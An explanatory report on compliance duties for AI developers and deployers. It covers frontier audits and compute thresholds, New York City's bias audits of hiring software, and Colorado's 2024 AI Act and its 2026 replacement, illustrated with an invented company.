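# Compliance assessment for AI: record-keeping, third-party audit and government notification of very large training runs

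## What is checked, who checks it and what triggers the duty

Compliance assessment is any check of whether a company or an AI system meets requirements set by a statute, a regulator or the company's own published rules. The check can range from an official's quick look through a file to months of staff interviews and system tests by outside experts. Laws in the United States and the European Union now impose such checks on very different firms, from an employer that ranks job applicants with purchased software to a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training one model.

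Outsiders need these checks because they can see little of what happens inside an AI company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who carry out a company's safety rules know whether the company follows them, but customers, governments, rival firms and often the company's own board do not. Many other industries rely on outside inspection to provide this information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

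### Five duties

Five duties recur in these laws and proposals: record-keeping, self-assessment, compliance audit, adequacy assessment and notification. Pellworth, an invented company with 300 employees, helps show how they differ. It trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it. Its personnel office also uses the model to rank job applicants, so Pellworth is both a developer and a deployer (a company that uses an AI system).

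Pellworth has published a safety framework, a developer's own written rules for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Such frameworks typically cover biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control of a model, and twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Pellworth promises that staff will test each new model before release for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, that the head of safety will sign off the results, and that the company will "consider appropriate safeguards" if the results are worrying.

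Keeping records is the lightest duty. Pellworth logs each test with the date, the model version, the result and the signature. If the model later does harm, an investigator can reconstruct the order of events and find, for example, that the test took place two days after the release. But the log omits anything nobody wrote down, such as a warning an engineer gave over lunch, and it changes little if nobody ever asks for it. How long records are kept also matters, since harm may surface years later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on developers of the most advanced models, would require large developers to keep each audit report in full for as long as they offer such a model and for five years after that.

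In a self-assessment, Pellworth's own staff run the weapons test, check the ranking tool for bias and write up their findings. They know the model better than any outsider could, and no secrets leave the company. But the company that profits from an early launch also decides whether the launch is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a deadline. They also describe groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team dismiss their own doubts. Regulators still accept self-assessment, partly because it is cheap. It makes up much of the EU's conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale.

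In a compliance audit, an outside auditor takes the rules as given and compares Pellworth's conduct with them. The auditor should be a third party, meaning someone other than the company, its customers or its business partners. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors are likely to have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than internal ones. Pellworth's auditor reads the log, talks to the testers and discovers that they tested an earlier version of the model than the one the company released. The testers had left this out of their own report because they thought the difference was trivial.

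Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may also pass developers that should fail, because an auditor who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, and employees who fear retaliation may hold back in interviews. Even an auditor who makes no mistakes has no reason to ask whether the weapons test was any good.

That question belongs to an adequacy assessment, in which an outsider judges whether Pellworth's rules and safeguards are good enough. The assessor examines the test itself, not only the log, and finds that it consists of forty multiple-choice questions. These show that the model knows some biology, but they are weak evidence of whether it could coach a novice through laboratory work.

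Adequacy is difficult to assess because the standard for it is unclear. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. The FRONTIER Act treats mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but two honest assessors could weigh these differently. An adequacy assessment can also miss plain breaches if the assessor finds the rules sound without checking whether anybody follows them.

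Notification is a duty to tell a government that a model, training run or computing cluster exists or is planned. Pellworth files a form with its name, the expected size of the run and the start date. Officials then know about the model months before the public does, and know whom to call. They do not learn what the model can do, because Pellworth has not trained it yet, and they do not hear about runs too small to trigger the duty. Somebody may also have to check the form. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for the computation used in training.

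The word "audit" covers several methods of outside assessment. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck distinguishes people who generate new facts, for instance by testing a model or trying to break into a company's network, from people who weigh existing evidence. He doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both, since the skills seem so different. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done both. It tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models.

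Pellworth's auditor needed only existing documents to find the mistake about versions, but an assessor judging the weapons test might want to run a better test. In either case, the public may be told only that, in Buck's words, "based on private facts, things look ok", and would have to trust that judgement without being able to inspect the facts behind it.

### How a company can pass an audit of weak rules

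Pellworth can keep its third promise, to consider safeguards, without responding adequately to a dangerous test result. Suppose the weapons test gives alarming results. The managers meet for twenty minutes, discuss a filter that would block dangerous questions, decide that it would annoy customers, and release the model without it. The minutes record all of this. The framework required the company to consider safeguards and it did, so a compliance auditor has to pass it on this point, though an adequacy assessor reading the same minutes would fail it.

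Real frameworks have clauses like this. Homewood and colleagues quote one from Anthropic, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before it makes certain final decisions. Anthropic complies whether or not it consults an expert. When almost any behaviour satisfies a company's commitments, they say, a review risks becoming box-ticking. They propose if-then commitments, in which a specified finding obliges the company to respond in a specified way. If Pellworth had promised to install a filter whenever the model scored above 60 percent, the auditor could have found a breach.

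In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve published frameworks on how much they commit companies to, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere's lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development. But a company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

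These percentages depend on how the criteria were chosen and weighted, and another scorer would do both differently. The criteria follow a risk management scheme that people from the same organisation, SaferAI, helped to write. The percentages also measure only what companies promise in the documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. That finding depends much less on the scoring and is more useful to anyone planning an audit.

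The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes external assessment of compliance with these frameworks as limited because the frameworks are new, little public information is available and there are no standardised external audits.

American legislators have begun to assess compliance and adequacy separately. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives in June, provided for a single "audit and assessment" that covered both. Under the FRONTIER Act, dated a month later, a third party would audit whether a large developer followed its own framework. For the very largest developers, an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor, would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate.

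### What triggers a duty

A law also has to say whom it binds. The triggers legislators usually choose are the type of use, the number of employees, revenue, development spending and training compute. Pellworth would meet only some of these.

A duty triggered by the type of use can apply whatever the size of the company or the model. New York City's rules for hiring software and the EU's rules for high-risk systems work this way. Pellworth comes under such rules because it ranks job applicants, and would even if its model were tiny. Laws more often use employee counts to exempt companies than to trigger duties. Colorado, for example, exempts small employers from some duties. Such an exemption makes sense for a shop that buys a hiring tool, but less sense for a developer, since a few dozen people with enough money can train a very capable model.

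The FRONTIER Act classes a developer as "large" if, over the preceding three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Revenue is a rough guide to what a company can afford, and development spending is a rough guide to what it is building. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a laboratory that spent $3 billion but had no revenue would not count as large.

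Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10^26, and US bills and laws use the same figure to define a "frontier developer". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using a threshold to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but advises against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

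All of these are proxies for danger. Brundage and colleagues would rather define the frontier by what models can do, and include any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They concede that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and for a company to predict. Pellworth can easily look up its revenue, but it would have to run many tests and compare its scores with its competitors' to learn whether it is within a year of the frontier.

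### Counting training compute and putting a price on it

Engineers usually measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind that AI chips perform. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, whose top speed is 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

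For a language model there is a handy approximation that needs no knowledge of the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which adds four. (Some models use only a part of their parameters for any given token, and then only that part counts.)

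Pellworth trains its model, which has 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11), on 33 trillion tokens (3.3 × 10^13). Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is 9.9 × 10^25, or about 10^26 FLOP.

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which stages of training count. Estimates of training compute usually cover only pre-training, the last big run on general text. By that count, Pellworth is one percent below a threshold of 10^26. The FRONTIER Act adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of improving a model after pre-training, and the EU's AI Act also uses the cumulative total. If this later work adds two percent, Pellworth exceeds the threshold.

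In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought that counting fine-tuning compute was impractical and hardly worthwhile, because fine-tuning usually took about one percent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew of. That argument is now weaker. By January 2026 Brundage and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning had grown in relative importance, and they warned against tying rules to pre-training alone.

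The cost of a training run can be estimated from an assumed chip speed and price. An illustrative speed is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, roughly two-fifths of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, because a real training run never keeps the chips fully busy. At that speed and an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs about $140 million. Some 32,000 chips would finish the run in three months. At the same rates, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's figure, would cost about $14 million, and a billion dollars would buy about 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

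Two dollars an hour was a low price for renting an H100 in the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a rate of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those rates, Pellworth's run costs about $190 million or $245 million, and a billion dollars buys only 5.3 × 10^26 or 4.1 × 10^26 operations. Prices may be falling again. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden glut. Large developers that own their chips, or rent them for years at a time, have different costs.

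The sum also leaves out salaries, data, and the experiments that failed or prepared for the final run. Pellworth's total development cost could therefore be several times the cost of the run. A spending trigger and a compute trigger can cover different companies even when legislators intend them to cover the same ones.

### Proportionality

Proportionality is the principle that the burden of a duty should match the risk it addresses and the means of those who bear it. Legislators who apply it try to avoid burdening harmless firms or missing dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act addresses both problems by directing officials to set thresholds that cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest.

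The first error hurts small companies most, because part of the cost of an audit is the same for every company. Each must negotiate the terms, supervise access to confidential papers and take part in interviews, and Homewood and colleagues think this alone may put third-party reviews out of reach for smaller AI firms. Brundage and colleagues add that a start-up facing an audit it cannot manage might never launch its product, and regulators would not see that loss. They suggest that technically competent officials could be allowed to grant quick exemptions, though they expect any method to be somewhat imprecise.

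The second error is harder to fix by moving a threshold. Suppose Pellworth also trains a small model on the genetic sequences of viruses, using 10^23 FLOP, or about $140,000 of chip time at $2 per chip-hour. This model might be more dangerous than the company's flagship, but it is a thousand times too small to meet a threshold of 10^26. Lowering the threshold enough to cover it would also cover a great many harmless models. A rule based on the type of use or the kind of training data could cover it without covering the harmless ones.

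## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's rules for hiring software depend on how the software is used. *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023, after employers, software vendors and advocacy groups had commented on two drafts of the detailed rules.

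### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to score, rank or categorize people, or to make recommendations about them. It applies only if the computer itself determines at least some of the inputs and their importance, so it does not cover a spreadsheet that adds up points awarded by a manager.

The software's output must also weigh heavily in the decision. Under the department's rules, this means that the employer considers nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence, including a human's judgement.

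Small changes in weighting can therefore decide whether the law applies. Suppose Pellworth has an office in New York and interviews every applicant. It gives the model's ranking 40 percent of the weight in its decision, the interview 40 percent and references 20 percent. The ranking does not outweigh the interview, so Pellworth needs no audit. If it moved one percentage point from the interview to the ranking, it would need an audit. It would also need one if the ranking alone decided who got an interview, because the law covers early screening as well as the final choice.

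According to guidance in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and fully remote jobs associated with such an office. It also covers employment agencies located in the city. It does not cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position.

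Small employers that use such a tool have the same duties as large ones, but they may not have to buy their own audits. A vendor can commission one audit for all its customers, and an employer using the tool for the first time may rely on it. After that, the employer may rely on a shared audit only if it has given the auditor data from its own use of the tool. The employer remains responsible for making sure that an audit took place, even if the vendor arranged it.

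### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to Pellworth, and the tool selects 40 of the women and 60 of the men. The selection rates are 20 percent for women and 30 percent for men. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, for women and 1.00 for men.

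Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The combinations can reveal gaps that are not visible in the broader groups. In an example the city published with its rules, a tool selects 48 percent of men and 47 percent of women, which gives women a ratio of 0.979. But it selects 52.2 percent of white men and only 42.0 percent of Black men, which gives Black men a ratio of 0.806.

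The ratio is unstable for very small groups. The lowest ratio in the city's example is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as this one does. That avoids publishing a number that is mostly due to chance, but the smallest groups may then have no published ratio.

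Some tools score applicants and leave the choice to staff. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and compares the share of each group that scored above it. This can miss a large disparity at the top of the list. If 100 of Pellworth's 200 female applicants and 100 of its 200 male applicants score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00, even if the twenty highest scores all belong to men and Pellworth interviews only those twenty.

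The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. Pellworth must publish its 0.67 but may keep using the tool, and the department's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to the results. Federal guidelines from 1978, which use the same calculation, treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city did not adopt that figure as a limit. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

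One argument for leaving out a pass mark is that the ratio does not show whether a tool is fair or works well. A fair tool can have a low ratio if the groups differ in relevant experience, and a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 in a large sample. Applicants, journalists and lawyers are supposed to be able to question poor figures, but they can do so only if employers publish them.

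### The auditor and the data

An auditor must be able to judge the tool impartially. Nobody who helped develop, distribute or use the tool may audit it, even after changing jobs. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material financial interest in either. Pellworth, which built its own tool, could not use its own staff or a former engineer who had worked on the tool. But the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, and the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor. Researchers have measured the effects of this arrangement in factory inspections and elsewhere.

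*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the New York law as a case study, points out that the rules also leave auditors largely free to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The data must normally come from real use of the tool. If there is too little, the auditor may use test data. The department requires an explanation of where the test data came from but has set no other requirements for them, and it has not defined how much real data is too little. Auditors may not guess an applicant's sex or race from other information, such as a name, so they leave out people who did not state it and report how many they left out.

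Sharing data between employers makes audits cheaper, but it can hide the results at any one employer. Suppose Pellworth sells its tool to other companies, where the tool selects 1,440 of 4,800 women and 1,440 of 4,800 men, or 30 percent of each. Adding Pellworth's own applicants brings the totals to 1,480 of 5,000 women and 1,500 of 5,000 men. The ratio in the shared audit is 0.99, and Pellworth can publish that in place of its own 0.67.

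### Publication, notice and fines

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to it, on its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data and, for each group, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio. The employer must also state when it began using the tool. The law does not require the employer to send any of this to the city.

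An employer must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool, and the qualifications or characteristics it assesses, at least ten business days before using it on them. The employer can give this notice in the job advertisement, by mail or email, or in a general notice on the careers section of its website. Applicants may ask for a different selection process or an accommodation, for instance because of a disability, but the law does not require the employer to offer a different process. On written request, the employer must also explain within 30 days what data the tool collects, where they come from and how long it keeps them, unless its website already does.

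The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts separately, so an employer that runs an unaudited tool for thirty days risks a fine of up to $44,000 for the missing audit. Each failure to notify an applicant is a further violation, so a company with thousands of applicants could owe far more. But few employers will worry about these fines if they think nobody is likely to check whether they comply.

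### Why so few employers have published audits

Employers have published few audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Groves and colleagues, who counted 19 in the first six months of enforcement. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues worked with student investigators to search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent).

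Those figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because outsiders cannot tell how many of the 391 use tools that it covers. An employer with no report on its website may use no such software, may give it no more weight than an interview, or may be breaking the law. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that employers can properly regard themselves as outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. Each employer makes this judgement itself, with what *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls "unfettered discretion", and need not tell anyone the result. The count of notices also misses employers that lawfully email them to applicants instead of posting them.

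This discretion probably also skews the published audits. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 gives rejected applicants a number to take to a lawyer, and it can avoid publishing by deciding that its tool falls outside the law. Employers with the worst results therefore have the most reason to read the definition narrowly, or to reduce the tool's weight on paper. Even if every published ratio looked good, the ratios would be weak evidence about hiring software across the city.

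### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state's auditors interviewed city officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's line for information and complaints. The auditors also repeated a check that the department had carried out on 32 companies with published bias audits.

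DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems. The auditors' findings concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Because both teams examined the same companies, the gap must come largely from how closely they looked or how strictly they read the rules. DLA Piper also reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

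The "potential" violations that the state's auditors identified were suspected ones, which the department had yet to investigate fully. The sample also included only companies that had published something, so it cannot show how many others used a covered tool and published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violators, but it received only two in the whole period under review, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). This was partly because complaints went astray. DLA Piper reports that three quarters of the auditors' test calls never reached the department, and Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to take the matter up with the employer accused of the violation. Getting every call through would not have solved the problem, however, because an applicant rejected by a company using an undisclosed tool has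 no reason to suspect a violation.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more technical help with reviewing bias audits, and checks on whether employers renewed them each year. It would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had identified. Without those steps, the department's lack of evidence for widespread non-compliance is only weak evidence that most employers comply.

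### Changes in 2026

In 2026 the department gained a more combative commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the department, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The added resources address the shortage that the department had given as its reason for waiting for complaints. In an autumn speech, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

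The council has shown interest in the subject but has not changed the duties of private employers. *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees. In May, council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement action but could not impose fines itself.

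The definition that lets employers decide whether the law covers them also looks likely to stay for now. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, proposes new consumer protection rules on hidden fees, subscriptions and funeral prices, but no change to the rules on hiring tools in the same chapter.

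## Colorado's records and its exemption for small employers

Colorado's legislature chose a lighter method than New York's. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required companies that use AI to make important decisions about people to assess their own systems and keep records, which the state's attorney general could have asked to see. It would not have required an outside audit. It would also have excused small employers from most of the paperwork if they used bought software as its maker intended.

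The state never put the Act into practice. The legislature postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law whose duties begin on January 1, 2027. The new law makes companies keep records for three years, but it drops both the self-assessments and the exemption.

### What the 2024 Act asked of companies

The Act covered any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". These are decisions with a significant effect on whether people can get education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, or on what they pay for it. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted in the decision and could change it. This test is much easier to meet than New York's. New York's law doesn't cover Pellworth's ranking as long as the ranking counts for no more than the interview, but Colorado's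 would have, because the ranking could still change who gets the job.

The aim was to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics. Both developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

A lender that buys a scoring tool cannot easily see how the tool works, so the Act made developers supply that information. They had to describe the system's uses and limits, summarize its training data, explain how they had tested it for discrimination and give instructions for monitoring it. If a developer learned that its system had probably discriminated against people, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known customer.

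Deployers had more duties, including a risk management program and an impact assessment of each system. They had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and check each year that the system was not discriminating. They had to tell people about the system before using it on them. Anyone they turned down was entitled to the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

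Pellworth's impact assessment would have described the ranking tool's purpose, input data and scores, and how staff monitor it. Pellworth would also have analysed whether the tool might discriminate and what the company had done about that. But the Act prescribed no test, so the company could have chosen its own measures. A New York audit, by contrast, has to include Pellworth's impact ratio of 0.67 for women.

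### Records the attorney general could demand

A deployer had to keep every impact assessment, and the records behind it, for at least three years after it last used the system. A company that used one tool for six years would have kept its first assessment for about nine. The attorney general could demand these records and the risk management policy, and the company would have had 90 days to hand them over. The attorney general could demand developers' documentation in the same way. The Act exempted all these documents from the state's open records law, so rejected applicants and journalists could not have used that law to see them.

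A deployer could hire someone else to write the assessment, but the Act did not require that person to be independent. The engineer who built Pellworth's tool could have assessed it, which New York forbids.

Companies had some reason to do the assessments honestly. If they met the Act's requirements, a court would presume they had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through its own review, testing or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognized risk management framework. But an assessment that described a bias the company had not fixed would have been damaging to hand over. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, which required no routine inspections, so a careless assessment might have gone unread for years.

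### The exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees

The Act excused some small deployers from the risk management program, the impact assessments and their records, the yearly check for discrimination and a public statement about their systems. To qualify, a deployer had to meet five conditions for as long as it used the system:

- It had fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees, so 80 half-time workers would count as 40.
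- It did not use its own data to train the system.
- It used the system for the purposes the developer had disclosed.
- The system's continued learning drew on data from sources other than the deployer.
- It gave consumers access to any impact assessment it had received from the developer that covered much the same ground as its own would have.

Read literally, the fourth condition excluded a tool that had stopped learning altogether, though legislators presumably meant only to rule out learning from the deployer's data. The last condition had a more serious gap, because developers had to supply the information needed for an assessment but did not have to write one. If a developer wrote none, the deployer would apparently have had nothing to publish and could have been exempt while using a system that nobody had assessed.

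Suppose a lender with 30 full-time employees buys a tool that scores applicants for personal loans, and uses it unchanged. The lender is not a bank or credit union, since the Act had separate provisions for those. It qualifies for the exemption if it uses the tool as the vendor intended, the tool is not trained on the lender's data, and the lender shares any suitable assessment it has from the vendor. It must still take reasonable care, tell applicants about the tool, explain refusals and hear appeals. If it discovers discrimination, it must also notify the attorney general within 90 days. However, the exemption removes the requirement for a yearly check, which makes the lender less likely to discover discrimination.

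If the lender trains the tool on the repayment histories of its own past borrowers, it immediately loses the exemption, even though it still has only 30 employees. The vendor's assessment no longer describes the tool the lender is using, and the new data may have introduced a bias. For example, if the lender's staff used to turn down most applicants from one neighbourhood, the tool has few examples of people there who repaid their loans. The lender must do its own assessment of the retrained tool, check the tool every year and keep the records. If the training created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, the lender would also count as a developer, but it would not have to write a developer's documentation unless it supplied the tool to another company.

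The condition about training made sense because it required the company that made a change to assess it. The number of employees is a poorer guide to risk. A firm of 30 with an online application form can score 100,000 applicants a year, while a firm of 60 might use a hiring tool twice. The Act did let a deployer's size affect how elaborate its risk management program had to be, which is closer to the EU's relief for small companies. But the minimum contents of an impact assessment were the same for everyone.

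### Delay and replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's official bill record, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that the bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, and its duties were due to start on February 1, 2026. But he urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before then, according to the National Law Review.

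Lawmakers struggled to agree on how to amend the Act. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, mentions failed attempts in the 2025 session. In a special session that August, lawmakers passed SB25B-004, which moved the Act's start date to June 30, 2026, according to a later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

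The Act also faced a challenge in federal court, which temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the Act's replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14. Robert Rodriguez was a sponsor of both the 2024 Act and the replacement.

The dates in the replacement make it unclear whether the 2024 Act ever took effect. The part that repeals the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties began on June 30, 2026 and last until the end of the year. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) nevertheless concluded that the 2024 Act would not take effect. The question has had little practical importance because the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the old law over the summer, according to another law firm, Lowenstein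 Sandler.

In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* that the new law might also be delayed, because of a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave January 1 as the start date.

### What applies from January 2027

The 2026 Act covers software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output must affect the result and be more than a trivial factor. Decisions about legal services are no longer covered, but decisions about jobs and loans still are.

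Colorado no longer exempts small employers. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the duties apply to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, do not apply to a business with revenue below about $28 million unless it either handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

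Colorado's small employers lose the exemption but also most of the duties from which it protected them. For the 30-person lender, the two laws compare as follows:

| Duty | 2024 Act, tool unchanged | 2024 Act, tool trained on the lender's data | 2026 Act, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants about the tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain a refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Offer human review on request or appeal | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
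| Run a risk management program | No | Yes | No |
| Assess the tool every year | No | Yes | No |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep records | No specific duty | Until three years after last use | For three years after each decision |

A small lender that uses its tool unchanged therefore gains a record-keeping duty from which the 2024 Act would have exempted it. Much of the rest may fit into its existing routine, since federal law already requires lenders to send a notice when they refuse credit, and the lender can add the information Colorado requires to that notice.

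The three-year retention period is unchanged, but the required records are different. Deployers must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied, which may include the software version and a change log. Developers must keep version numbers, change logs and notices to customers for three years after creating them. Without impact assessments, these records might show that a lender sent the right letters but not whether its tool treated women and men differently. The attorney general also loses the specific right to demand documents within 90 days and will have to rely on the investigative powers in the state's general consumer protection law.

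The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require fairly specific explanations. Pellworth would have to give a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision and, if a score was one of them, the score itself. Saying only that the decision followed its internal standards would not be enough. A company that could not accurately explain how its tool had influenced a decision would be breaking the law.

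That draft rule gives companies a reason to understand their software and keep good records. But even when a company explains each refusal correctly, people can still miss a pattern across them. Pellworth could accurately explain all 160 of its rejections of women, and none of the women would learn from their letters that the tool selected men 1.5 times as often as women.

### Costs and objections

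In the 2026 Act, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the budget year 2026–27, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days a week. The law will be in force for only half of that year, and the department already has consumer protection staff. Even so, such a small sum suggests that legislators did not expect the state to inspect many companies.

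In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the department has published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The Chamber represents businesses of all sizes, and the smallest most need such an estimate because fixed costs burden them most.

The Chamber's other main objection is that the final rules will appear shortly before companies must follow them. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw argues that this statement is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules before the first duties take effect. Technology and banking groups also objected to the short preparation time at a hearing on October 26, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer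 Compliance Window*.

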